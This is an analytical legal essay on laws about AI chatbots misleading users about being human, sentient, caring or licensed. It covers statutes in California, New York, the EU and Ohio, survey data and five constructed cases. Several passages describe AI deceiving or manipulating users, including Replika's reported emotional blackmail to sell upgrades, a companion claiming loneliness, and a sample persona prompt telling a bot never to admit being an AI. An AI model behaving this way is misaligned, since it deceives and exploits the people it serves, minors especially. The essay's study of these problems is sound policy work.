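# Drafting enforceable rules against false beliefs that AI systems create about what they are

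## What the law now asks AI systems to say about themselves

People who talk to a chatbot sometimes come to believe that a human is writing the replies, that the program has feelings, that it cares about them in particular, or that it is licensed to practice medicine or law. Some of these beliefs are plainly false, and others nobody can yet confirm or rule out. Since 2018 the European Union and a dozen US states have passed laws on the subject. Most require a notice telling the user that the system is an AI and not a human. The newest also forbid a chatbot to say certain things about itself, at least to children.

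A chatbot's operator is the business that makes it available to users. EU law puts the equivalent duty on the "provider," who develops the system and markets it under its own name. A companion chatbot is one that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations, and statutes differ on how far that term covers general assistants, such as those used for homework and email. The beliefs at issue here are about the AI's nature. Misleading a user about the world, for example by giving the wrong date for a battle, is a different legal problem.

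### Why people see a person in the program

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist with simple text processing. Many early users reportedly believed it understood them, even after hearing how little it could do. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" when people read more comprehension or empathy into a program than its workings warrant. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the explanations. Humans live in groups and rely on guessing what others believe and intend. According to one theory, they overextend this habit because mistaking a bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal. Language strengthens the tendency because, until recently, only people could produce long, fitting replies on any topic, so listeners take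 fluent talk as a sign of a mind. The response may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer. This is a problem for any law that relies on notices, since a notice can correct the belief "this is a human" without changing the belief "it cares about me".

The same review distinguishes anthropomorphism, which is the user's interpretation, from anthropomorphic design, which is the names, voices, emotional language and first-person talk that a company builds into its system. A statute can regulate the design far more easily than the interpretation.

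Companies also have a reason to build it in, because a business that sells subscriptions or advertising earns more when users come back, and a user who feels missed has a motive to do so. WSHU (2025), a public radio station, reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said companion systems store users' preferences and are designed to keep them engaged. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, an analysis of a 2026 bill, cites studies pointing to the chatbots' "addictive nature." LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who carried New York's 2026 bill, said AI companies had "profited from rolling out chatbots to underage consumers." These arguments come from people trying to pass or defend a law. They also concern engagement in general, and a chatbot can keep users coming back without deceiving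 them about what it is.

### The parts of an enforceable rule

An enforceable rule must specify whom it covers, what it forbids or requires, what state of mind counts, how to prove a breach, and what the consequences are. Getting even one of these wrong can make a law impossible to apply. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), usually written S9051B, is a useful example because it addresses all five.

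A law must first define which systems it covers, which is harder than it seems. New York's S9051B applies to anyone who provides a generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it covers general assistants as well as companions. It exempts customer-service bots only if they cannot respond on other topics. A bank's help bot that a teenager can coax into discussing a breakup would lose the exemption. California's 2025 companion law, SB 243, starts from a narrower definition. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*, a law firm's summary, says it targets systems that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. A law must also define whom it protects, and S9051B protects users under 18.

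A law can require disclosure, as the notice laws do, or prohibit certain conduct. S9051B bans twelve features, including outputs suggesting that the companion is human, is alive or has human emotions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), an early statute on automated online accounts, combines the two approaches. It forbids some uses of a hidden bot but does not hold liable anyone who discloses that the account is a bot.

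The laws differ most in how they treat state of mind. SB 1001 applies only to a person who uses a bot with the intent to mislead others about its artificial identity, and it adds further conditions about purpose. The EU's AI Act does not require intent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that providers must design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Under S9051B, the only relevant knowledge is of the user's age. The bill defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. On its own, that definition would reward operators for never asking, but another clause lets an operator offer the banned features only if the user is not a covered minor and the operator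 has used an approved method to establish that. An operator that offers them without checking is therefore in breach even if the user is an adult.

The state of mind that a rule requires, if any, largely determines what evidence a regulator needs. To show intent, the regulator needs internal messages, design documents or the instructions that the company gave the model. To show that a system misleads people, the regulator needs evidence of how people understand the system. A transcript may be enough to show a banned output. Some newer laws are meant to create evidence in advance. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, requires independent audits of whether operators have followed the law.

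Finally, a rule needs consequences for violators. Under S9051B, the state attorney general can sue for civil penalties, among other remedies, while SB 243 lets injured users bring their own suits. SB 1001's own chapter specifies no penalty or enforcer, so anyone who wants to enforce it has to rely on other law.

### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish between a precise rule, which defines in advance what counts as a breach, and an open standard, which states the aim in general words and leaves a regulator or court to decide how it applies. For example, a speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard.

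One of the twelve features in S9051B is the use of health information, or other matters personal to the user, that the system acquired from that user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. An examiner can check this by comparing two timestamps, but the rule has odd results. A system may draw on a 14-year-old's account of a heartbreak from eleven hours ago, provided the session never ended, but may not remind the same child of a nut allergy mentioned yesterday, although most parents would welcome the reminder. Precise rules tend to prohibit some harmless conduct and to show operators exactly how close they can come to a violation.

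Another of the twelve categories covers features that are "deceptive as to minors" about the companion's mechanical and non-sentient nature. The statute defines the phrase by the capacity or tendency to deceive minors, expressly including credulous ones. That wording could cover deceptive features nobody had thought of in 2026, but operators may not learn what it prohibits until a court rules. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, made this complaint about several of New York's categories. She told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News as *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

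A clause can also look like a rule but work like a standard, so the wording of each clause matters more than the label on the statute. S9051B bans outputs that engage in "flattery or sycophancy" with the user, which sounds like a named feature, but the statute defines neither word. An engineer configuring a model and an auditor testing it both need to know whether "great question" counts as flattery.

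Legislatures often pass a general standard and leave the details to others. Colorado's 2026 law requires "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate emotional dependence, and in August 2026 the state's attorney general proposed rules on what would count as reasonable. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that the draft lists factors such as how effective the available safeguards are and how well the company tested, monitored, repaired and documented its system. No other state with such a law had comparable guidance at the time, so they expect Colorado's final rules could influence regulators and courts elsewhere. New York's statute similarly lets its attorney general designate further features as deceptive by regulation.

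The European Commission's guidelines turn the general duty to inform people into fairly concrete advice. Under them, for instance, a disclosure found only in the terms and conditions is not enough. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Following them gives an operator good evidence of care but doesn't guarantee that it complies with the Act.

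### How the laws arrived

The first of these laws dealt with bots that hid what they were in order to sell something or win a vote. Later laws mostly concern users who chose to talk to an AI but may still form mistaken beliefs about it. Legislative activity rose sharply in 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states. A law can take effect many months after it is signed, so the list gives both dates where they differ.

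- September 28, 2018: California approves SB 1001, its bot statute, which applies from July 1, 2019.
- June 13, 2024: The EU adopts the AI Act, which enters into force on August 1, 2024, with its transparency duties to follow two years later.
- May 2025: New York passes a companion law as part of its state budget, as WSKG (2025) reported. It takes effect on November 5, 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).
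- October 13, 2025: California's governor signs SB 243, the state's companion law, which takes effect on January 1, 2026.
- By September 1, 2026: Ten more states bring the total to twelve, by the count of Tobey and colleagues. Hawaii's law is already in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington start in 2027.
- August 2, 2026: The EU's duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI begins to apply. Amendments to the Act that July left this date alone, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.
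- September 10, 2026: California's governor signs SB 1119, on child safety. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) gives July 1, 2027 as the start of its main duties.
- October 28, 2026: New York's governor signs S9051B, the ban on twelve companion features for minors, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The 2026 California and New York statutes partly rework laws those states passed a year earlier. California's SB 1119 removes SB 243's separate duties toward users the operator knows are minors and requires risk assessments and audits instead. Eichen and Leong (2026) observe in *Adam's Law* that operators must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. If many operators choose the second option, the law will also change what chatbots tell adults. New York kept its 2025 companion law and added S9051B, so a companion used by a 15-year-old there will have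 to satisfy both.

### Five constructed cases

The following situations are constructed. They describe no actual product or lawsuit, and each is simple enough to run through very different statutes.

The European Commission lists making bookings among the tasks in which an AI agent must disclose that it is an AI. Without that disclosure, a phone agent with a human voice could say only true things about an appointment and still lead the person on the line to believe that a human is speaking. That person may never have signed up for an AI service or seen a screen where a notice could appear.

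(B) A general assistant playing a persona answers "yes" when a user sincerely asks whether it is a person. A persona is a character with a name, a history and a manner that an operator or a user tells a chatbot to play. A question is sincere if the user has stepped outside the story and wants the real answer. We can tell that the reply is false without a theory of consciousness. It is harder to tell a sincere question from a line of dialogue, because the wording can be identical.

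(C) An AI companion tells a user that it was lonely without them. The user, an adult in one version and a 14-year-old in the other, has seen the notice and knows that no human is writing. The companion doesn't claim to be human, but it encourages the user to believe that it has feelings and is attached to them. A standard notice does not mention feelings or attachment.

(D) A user asks an assistant whether it is conscious, and it says that it does not know. It neither claims nor denies having feelings. This may be the most accurate answer available, but it may still make the user more inclined to believe that the assistant is conscious.

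(E) An adult instructs an AI companion never to break character. The user knows what the system is and set up the fiction themselves, so a reminder every few hours would spoil it. But the instruction may still be in effect months later, when the user relies on the companion far more than when they wrote it.

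## Which beliefs about an AI a law can call false

A rule against deception requires a fact that the deceived person has got wrong. The phone agent with the human voice is easy to judge because the person on the line thinks they are talking to a human when they are talking to software. The assistant in case D, which says it does not know whether it is conscious, is harder to judge because nobody can say with confidence what the user ought to believe about that.

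Legislators have started to list such beliefs separately. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Josh Hawley has redrafted, would bar public chatbots from claiming to be human or presenting themselves, directly or indirectly, as licensed professionals. Another U.S. Senate draft (2026), which appeared on Senator Jon Husted's website in July, would require operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from misleading a minor into thinking it is human, from claiming to be a licensed medical or mental health professional, and from simulating a romance with a minor. Including the beliefs that these drafts leave out, there are five in total.

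| Belief | What would show it false | How sure anyone can be | Where the law names it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is human | Records showing that software produced the words | Almost certain | SB 1001, the EU's AI Act, S9051B, both Senate drafts |
| It is conscious or has feelings | No accepted test | Open, though doubtful for current systems | S9051B, for minors |
| It has a relationship with the user or cares about them | Server records, for some claims; no test for the feeling itself | Mixed | S9051B and the Husted draft, for minors |
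| It holds a professional license | The licensing board's register | Almost certain | Both Senate drafts; S9051B bans implying a professional relationship with a minor |
| It acts for the user and not for its operator | The operator's instructions, training goals and contracts | Depends on the product | None of these directly |

### What records can settle

An operator can ordinarily tell from its logs whether a person or a program wrote a message. This is harder when employees take over some chats, but the logs can still show who wrote what. The Washington State Legislature's bill *ESSB 5984* covers more than outright claims to be human. It would require companion operators to take reasonable measures against any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. That would cover the persona in case B, which answers "yes" when a user sincerely asks if it is human, and also one that dodges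 the question and complains about its commute.

Licenses are just as easy to check, since a licensing board can look up whether it issued one. But a license is different from competence, and some bills conflate the two. Missouri's HB 2035, which had passed a third reading in the House when LexBlog described it, would forbid developers from advertising that an AI can act as a mental health professional or provide therapy. A chatbot can't hold a license until some state decides to license software, but whether it can do what a therapist does depends on patients' outcomes, and the answer may change with the next model.

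Beliefs about a relationship can be partly checked against server logs. In case C, the companion tells a user that it was lonely without them, which includes a claim about the time between two conversations. If the operator's servers ran nothing for this user between Tuesday and Thursday, no process existed then that could have been lonely, and the statement is false on almost any theory of consciousness. "I thought about you all day" would be false for the same reason. The logs would not refute "I'm happy you're back," which is about the present. They would also help less against a companion that runs in the background, for instance to plan its next message.

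The word "relationship" is also ambiguous. Someone who has talked to an AI companion every night for a year has a relationship with it in at least one ordinary sense. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) calls the question of whether such relationships are "real" deeply personal and philosophical. New York's S9051B avoids that question by banning outputs "stating or implying" a personal relationship with a minor, whether or not they are true.

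Whether an assistant acts for its user varies from product to product and sometimes from one answer to the next. A travel assistant that ranks hotels by the commission they pay is working for its operator, even if it sounds like a friend. The evidence is in contracts, the operator's instructions to the model and the goals the operator trained it to pursue. Companion chatbots raise the same issue. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) cites records of one, Replika, using emotional blackmail to keep users talking and to sell upgrades. A user who took those pleas for affection was wrong about whose interests they served, whether or not the program felt anything.

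S9051B comes close to addressing users' beliefs about whom an AI serves when it bans outputs that put engagement ahead of safety guardrails, but that clause covers only what the system does, not what the user believes. The omission is odd because operators know whom their products serve, and a regulator with access to their documents could often prove it, whereas nobody can prove whether an AI is conscious.

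### How many people believe that a chatbot feels

New York's ban on features that are "deceptive as to minors" about a companion's "mechanical and non-sentient nature" depends on three premises: some features lead minors to believe that the companion is sentient, the companion is not sentient, and a feature that tends to create a false belief is deceptive. The state may therefore treat these features as deceptive and ban them.

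Surveys can test whether people form this belief, but the results depend heavily on the question. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for subjective experience on a scale from 1 to 100. About two thirds gave a rating above 1, and people who used ChatGPT more tended to give higher ratings. Those two thirds did not necessarily think ChatGPT was conscious, because someone who finds the idea very unlikely but does not rule it out could give a rating of 10.

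More direct questions produce lower figures. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, found that one in five US adults in 2023 believed that some existing AI systems were sentient. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked how likely it was that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2024. The median answer was 5 percent among 838 members of the US public and 1 percent among 582 AI researchers.

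These teams questioned adults, in 2023 and 2024, about AI in general or about ChatGPT. An attorney general enforcing New York's clause would want to know what teenagers believe about the companions they use now. *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (Alexander and Simon, 2025) cites a poll closer to that setting, in which the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, surveyed about 1,000 students in grades 9 to 12. Nineteen percent said that they or someone they knew had had a "romantic relationship" with an AI. This result doesn't show what the students believe about the AI, because a student can answer yes while thinking that it feels nothing.

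People often talk as if they believed things they don't. A driver says the navigation system wants her to turn left, and families name their robot vacuum. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* conversational agents (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) describes a long line of research in which people apply social rules to machines they know are not human. Psychologists separate mindful anthropomorphism, a considered judgment, from the mindless kind, which is closer to a reflex. Writing "thank you" or "she's in a mood today" is therefore little evidence of a belief, while refusing to delete an app for fear of hurting it is much better evidence.

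Drafters need to take the same care with chatbots' own words. "I think the museum closes at five" is a normal way to express uncertainty, but Babel and colleagues count "I think" as a way of hiding that the system is performing statistical calculations. A law based on that view would cover much of what an assistant writes. "I was lonely without you" has no everyday meaning other than a claim to have felt something. A drafter who wants to cover the claim of loneliness but not the sentence about the museum has to name feelings and experience in the rule, and leave out verbs like "think" and "want".

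### Whether anyone can show that the belief is false

Philosophers usually call a being conscious if it has any subjective experience, and sentient if it can feel things as good or bad. S9051B defines neither "sentient" nor "mechanical." People who testify on these bills also use the words differently. In *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, Evans (2025) reports that Cory Scott of Cleveland State University urged Ohio lawmakers to write "consciousness" instead of "sentience," arguing that animals are sentient but not rational decision makers.

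To conclude that a companion is not sentient, one must decide what sentience requires and find that the companion lacks it. Some researchers hold that consciousness depends on being alive. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version of this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) and considers real machine consciousness unlikely on current trajectories. Anyone who shares that view can rule out sentience in a chatbot because it isn't alive. Others accept computational functionalism, the theory that the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness on any hardware. They have to examine the system itself, and theories differ about what to look for. AI Frontiers names Jeff Sebo and Robert Long among the experts who believe that AI might be conscious or might become so.

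Writers who are not skeptics about AI consciousness also doubt that present systems are conscious. Tony Rost, director of an organization called The Harder Problem, writes in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that no current AI is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. Alexander and Simon, a human rights lawyer and a philosopher, also think today's systems are unlikely to be conscious.

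Asking a chatbot whether it has feelings doesn't help, because it learned to write from people who have them and would talk fluently about feelings whether or not it had any. Freire and colleagues therefore separate "as-if" descriptions of a system's goals or memory, which its behavior can support, from the stronger claim that it is conscious. Looking inside the model hasn't settled the question either. The Regulatory Review recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, reported emotion-like representations that drive a model's behavior. The team cautioned that this finding does not show whether the model feels anything.

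"Today's companions are not sentient" is thus probably true, but that may not be enough for a court. An operator facing New York's clause could admit that its companion talks about feelings and demand proof that it has none. The attorney general could then rely on the word "mechanical," because nobody disputes that the companion is software running on hardware. But a companion that tells a child "I'm a program, and I missed you" has accurately described itself as software, and the statute does not specify whether misleading a child about sentience alone would be enough. A careful attorney general would probably rely on the neighboring ban on outputs suggesting that the companion "experiences human emotions," which does not require proof of falsity.

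### States that would settle it by statute

A legislature could try to settle by statute whether AI is sentient. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems to be "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state." It adds that nobody may consider an AI to possess consciousness, self-awareness "or similar traits of living beings." AI could not marry, own property or serve as a company officer, and responsibility for harm would fall on the owner or user, or in some cases on a developer. The bill defines AI as any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, expressly including artificial superintelligence, so the declaration would cover both spellcheckers and systems that nobody has built yet. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*, titled the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act," is nearly the same, and Wisconsin legislators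 introduced a similar bill.

None of the three bills has become law. Ohio's had three committee hearings in October and November 2025, but its record lists no vote (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*). Trau (2026) reported on November 9, in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, that the legislature looked unlikely to pass any AI rules before its December deadline. Wisconsin's Assembly held a hearing on its version in February 2026 (Wisconsin Legislature, *Assembly Bill 959*, 2026), but the Senate's version failed on March 23 (PolicyRisk, *WI SB932*, 2026). AI Frontiers' September list of states with enacted laws does not include Missouri.

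The four states on that list, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, have laws about legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties. This capacity doesn't depend on having feelings, since corporations have it and dogs don't. Tennessee's law, tracked in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state code. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel also plans a bill on personhood.

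Commentary often treats the two kinds of bill as one. Rost's article counts at least nine states with bills or laws declaring that AI cannot have "consciousness, legal personhood, or moral status," which makes legislation about consciousness look more advanced than it is. The general declarations have stalled, so the reference to an AI companion's "non-sentient nature" in a New York child-safety law may be the closest any state has come to enacting such a declaration.

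### The case against certifying an open question

Alexander and Simon agree that people should not be able to marry a language model, but they oppose Ohio's approach. They point out that the law forbids marrying an animal without declaring that animals have no feelings, which is a question of fact the law does not need to decide. They contrast Ohio's bill, under which no test result could ever make a difference, with the US model rules for declaring a person brain dead, which set out scientific indicators that experts review and update.

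Rost objects that a declaration that happens to be right would read exactly the same as a wrong one, and that none of the bills includes a way to correct an error. He suggests a sunset clause, which would make a law lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. At a minimum, he wants legislators to have to review the law if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Britain took a comparable approach to animals by setting up a standing committee on sentience to advise Parliament.

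Rost also worries about research. After Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control in 1996 from using money to promote gun control, funding for research on gun violence fell 96 percent, although the law did not ban such research. The parallel is rather loose because, as Rost concedes, the AI bills do not change research budgets.

Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, has a religious reason for it and a practical one. He believes that humans bear God's image and that AI will "forever and always be non-sentient." No experiment could count against that belief, which is a good reason to keep it out of a statute that courts must apply to facts. His practical reason, as Evans reports it, is that courts must be able to blame a human when a machine does harm. This concern is serious, but it doesn't depend on whether AI is sentient, since employers are liable for harm their employees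 cause at work even though employees are conscious.

The Ohio bill would do little for users who form mistaken beliefs. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a LessWrong forum post summarizing a study of these bills, casts doubt on whether calling AI a non-person would stop a child from becoming attached to ChatGPT. HB 469 also has no rule about what a chatbot may tell its users, so the companion in case C could keep telling a 14-year-old that it was lonely. At most, a prosecutor could argue that because the bill declares AI nonsentient "for all purposes," any chatbot's claim to have feelings is false as a matter of law.

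### Drafting around the question

Defenders of such a declaration might answer that it is only a legal fiction, in which the law treats something as true for a purpose without claiming that it is. Adoption law, for example, treats a child as if the adoptive parents had been the parents from birth. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which analyzes bills for the legislature, uses wording that fits this idea when it describes AI under HB 469 as nonsentient "for all legal purposes." Such a fiction can be used to assign property and liability, but it can't be used to show that anyone was deceived, because a user who thinks a companion has feelings holds a belief about the companion and not about its status in Ohio law. In case D, the fiction would oddly make the assistant's "I don't know" wrong about Ohio law even though it is an honest answer about the facts. Tennessee's definition of "person"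 achieves what is useful in the fiction without referring to minds.

A better idea is to forbid unsupported claims instead of false ones. A claim is unsupported if whoever makes it lacks evidence to justify it, whether or not it is true. American advertising law already works this way: the Federal Trade Commission expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A firm that sells a pill as a cure without testing it can therefore be in breach even if the pill later proves effective. An operator whose AI companion says it was lonely has no such basis for that claim.

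Babel and colleagues call artificial selfhood "an explicit lie" but state in a footnote that they are agnostic about AI sentience. They define deception as changing someone's beliefs toward something known to be untrue. The same distinction resolves this tension, because an agnostic cannot claim to know that a product's claim to sentience is untrue, but can fairly object that its developer has no grounds for it.

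Case D passes this test easily. The Regulatory Review notes that Anthropic calls its model's moral status "deeply uncertain," so an assistant that admits uncertainty goes no further than at least one developer does. A flat "I have no feelings of any kind" is probably true, but it is harder to defend because it too goes beyond what anyone has shown. A regulator would have to decide how much evidence each answer needs, and any trial would involve many experts on consciousness.

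Legislatures can avoid that trial by forbidding an AI to claim that it is conscious or has feelings, without requiring it to claim the opposite. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists "claims of being human or sentient" among the outputs that state laws commonly require operators to guard against for minors. A transcript can prove that a chatbot made such a claim, and the legislature can justify the rule by the lack of support for the claim and the risk to children, without a theory of mind. The GUARD Act bill takes a similar approach in its definition of an AI companion, which covers a chatbot that keeps up a persona, "holds itself out as a sentient being" and simulates a lasting relationship. Operators would have to keep minors off such a chatbot, whether or not its claim to sentience is true. A ban on assertion would also forbid a true statement if an AI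 ever did become conscious, so Rost's sunset clause or review trigger would make sense here.

Whether case D is safe under such a rule depends on the rule's verb. "I don't know whether I'm conscious" does not assert or claim consciousness, but New York's statute covers outputs "suggesting" that a companion has human emotions, and its test for deception considers the effect on credulous minors. A 13-year-old could easily hear "I don't know" as a hesitant yes. A cautious operator would then train its assistant to tell minors "no," even though the law doesn't require that denial. The statute could prevent this by protecting accurate statements that the question is unresolved. The protection should cover only neutral answers to a user's question, since otherwise a companion could repeatedly bring up its possible inner life to keep a user from logging off.

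## Rules that turn on intent to deceive

A legislature must decide whether a chatbot's provably false claim is itself a breach or whether the rule also requires intent to deceive. An intent-based rule makes a company liable only if someone meant to deceive or knew that deception would result. California's SB 1001 is the best-known American example. New Jersey has a similar law against knowingly deceiving consumers with bots in online sales, according to *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), an overview by the law firm Cooley.

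### The elements of California's statute

The main sentence of SB 1001 is now section 17941 of California's Business and Professions Code, and its original wording was still in place in September 2025 (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*). The sentence contains several conditions, and anyone who sues must prove all of them.

The defendant must have used a bot online to communicate with a person in California. A bot is an "automated online account" whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person." This definition fits a fake profile on a social network but fits a phone agent badly, and it is debatable whether a chat window inside an app is an "account." A 2025 proposal to amend the law would have changed the wording to "account or application," which suggests that its drafters thought "account" alone was too narrow.

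The defendant must also have intended to mislead the other person about the bot's "artificial identity." That phrase covers the belief that a human is writing, but not the belief that the software has feelings or holds a nursing license.

The defendant must also have hidden what the bot is in order to knowingly deceive the person about "the content of the communication." Suppose a mattress shop runs a chat agent called Maria without disclosing that it is software. If the agent states the correct price and delivery date, the customer is mistaken only about what Maria is. If it adds that it has slept on this model for six years, the content is false too. Read literally, the statute covers only the second conversation. Summaries often omit this condition, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) does when it compares the Californian law with the European proposal. A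 court could perhaps treat the two deceptions as one, on the theory that a customer who imagines a human speaker misreads everything the bot writes. But that would make the words about content redundant, and courts usually avoid such readings.

Finally, the aim must be to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Lawyers have generally taken the commercial part to include any customer-service bot, according to Sampson and Van Eecke in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*. Schwartz (2019) points out that bots that provide a public service are largely unaffected. Bots that pretend to be human only to keep someone company are also largely unaffected.

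The statute protects anyone who discloses the bot, provided the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot talks to. The protection covers only liability under that section of the statute. Cooley's *California Regulates Online Bots* warns that a company could make the disclosure and still break the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business practices. The bot statute does not address a bot that discloses what it is in its first message and later denies it.

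The ban applies on any public-facing website or app, whatever its size. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that lobbied for changes to the bill, misread the final version when it praised it for targeting only platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. That number appears in the definition of "online platform," a term the statute uses only to say that it imposes no duty on the companies that run such platforms.

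An earlier draft would have been much easier to enforce. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018), an analysis from that April, describes an amendment that would have presumed intent to mislead whenever someone used a bot without disclosing it. A prosecutor would have needed to show little more than a missing notice, and the defendant would have had to explain it. The enacted law has no such presumption, and it adds the conditions about content and about a sale or vote.

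### Seven years without a known case

No California prosecutor appears to have announced a case under section 17941 since it took effect in July 2019. Private warnings or settlements may exist, but other operators cannot learn from them.

*Siri* (2018), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, predicted that the law's wording on intent and knowledge would make breaches harder to prove, but expected governments and individuals to try anyway. Stricke's *People v. Robots* (2020) set out a plan for enforcing the law, judged that commercial cases had the best chance, and suggested adding an enforcement provision. *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024), a study of AI accounts that spread political disinformation, still found it unclear how the law could be enforced.

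Because the bot law names no penalty, a plaintiff would probably sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue under it. A private person can sue only after losing money or property, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains. Someone who confided in an undisclosed bot for a month but bought nothing would have no claim.

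That same law may help explain why nobody uses section 17941. California courts treat a business practice as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. A prosecutor who finds a hidden sales bot can therefore use the general law without proving intent, although Cooley doubts the merits of such claims. The lack of cases could also mean that companies added notices because they are cheap, or that hidden bots went undetected. It is therefore weak evidence either way about whether section 17941 worked.

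The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit against OpenAI on November 15, 2026, but the case is about cybersecurity incidents and the testing of advanced models, not bots that pose as people.

Some legislators have tried to remove the intent requirement. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required anyone using an autonomous bot that could pass for a human to make sure the bot disclosed what it was at first contact and answered truthfully when asked. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *Bots* (2025), describes amendments that added civil penalties and named the officials who could enforce them. The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in committee that August.

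### Whose intent counts when a model writes the words

When an employee scripts a bot's lines, they have each false sentence in mind before a customer reads it. A language model writes its own replies, and often nobody at the company sees them before the user does.

*I Smell a Bot*, a law review article on SB 1001, describes bots as agents serving their human controllers. This comparison works well for assigning responsibility. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that under Utah's AI law, a company cannot defend itself by arguing that a bot made the statement. Skadden's *Recent Developments That Could Impact How Companies Offer AI-Based Customer Service Chatbots* (2024) summarizes a Canadian tribunal's decision that required Air Canada to honor incorrect information from its chatbot. But neither rule depends on an intent to mislead. When a salesman lies, the law can attribute his intent to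 his employer. It has no settled way of finding intent in a model, so a company can be responsible for the model's words without having the state of mind that section 17941 requires.

The first version of AB 410 avoided this problem by placing duties on the bot itself, which had to refrain from "attempting to mislead" people. The committee's amendments moved those duties to the person who uses the bot. The relevant intent must then be a human's, and several humans may be involved.

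The operator is the obvious defendant, since it chooses the product's purpose and usually writes the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. If a separate company developed the model, that company's training choices can make false claims more likely, but its staff may have been aiming for higher user ratings, and it doesn't "use" the bot to talk to the operator's customers.

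On platforms where anyone can publish a character, the person who most clearly intends to deceive may be a hobbyist. The hobbyist's persona file might read, "You are Dana, a nurse from Fresno. Never admit to being an AI." Its author may be anonymous, and Stricke discusses how the First Amendment limits subpoenas to unmask such people. The platform has money and a known address but may not intend to deceive anyone. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the European proposal reduced this difficulty by putting the duty to disclose on the provider, so a regulator need not identify the person behind the bot.

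A user who writes the Dana persona for their own entertainment deceives nobody. If the same user connects Dana to a dating site to sell strangers a fake investment, they count as the person using the bot, and the instructions they wrote are the evidence of their intent to deceive.

Intent is also hard to prove against a large company, where one employee may write the persona, another may run the tests and a third may handle the complaints. Courts have been reluctant to find an intent to deceive by combining the knowledge of people who never spoke to each other.

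### Four companies, one false answer

In case B, an assistant playing a persona answers "yes" when a user sincerely asks whether it is a person. The transcript would look the same whether or not the company intended to deceive users, so evidence of intent has to come from the company's files.

Suppose a company's system prompt includes the line "If a customer asks whether you are human, say yes," and a manager has written to a colleague that people spend more when they believe the AI is human. The company has direct intent because it wants customers to hold the false belief. The manager's message matters as much as the prompt, since the same line could belong to a detective game whose players all know they are questioning software. An investigator would also want the sign-up screens and advertisements, which show what the company expected users to understand.

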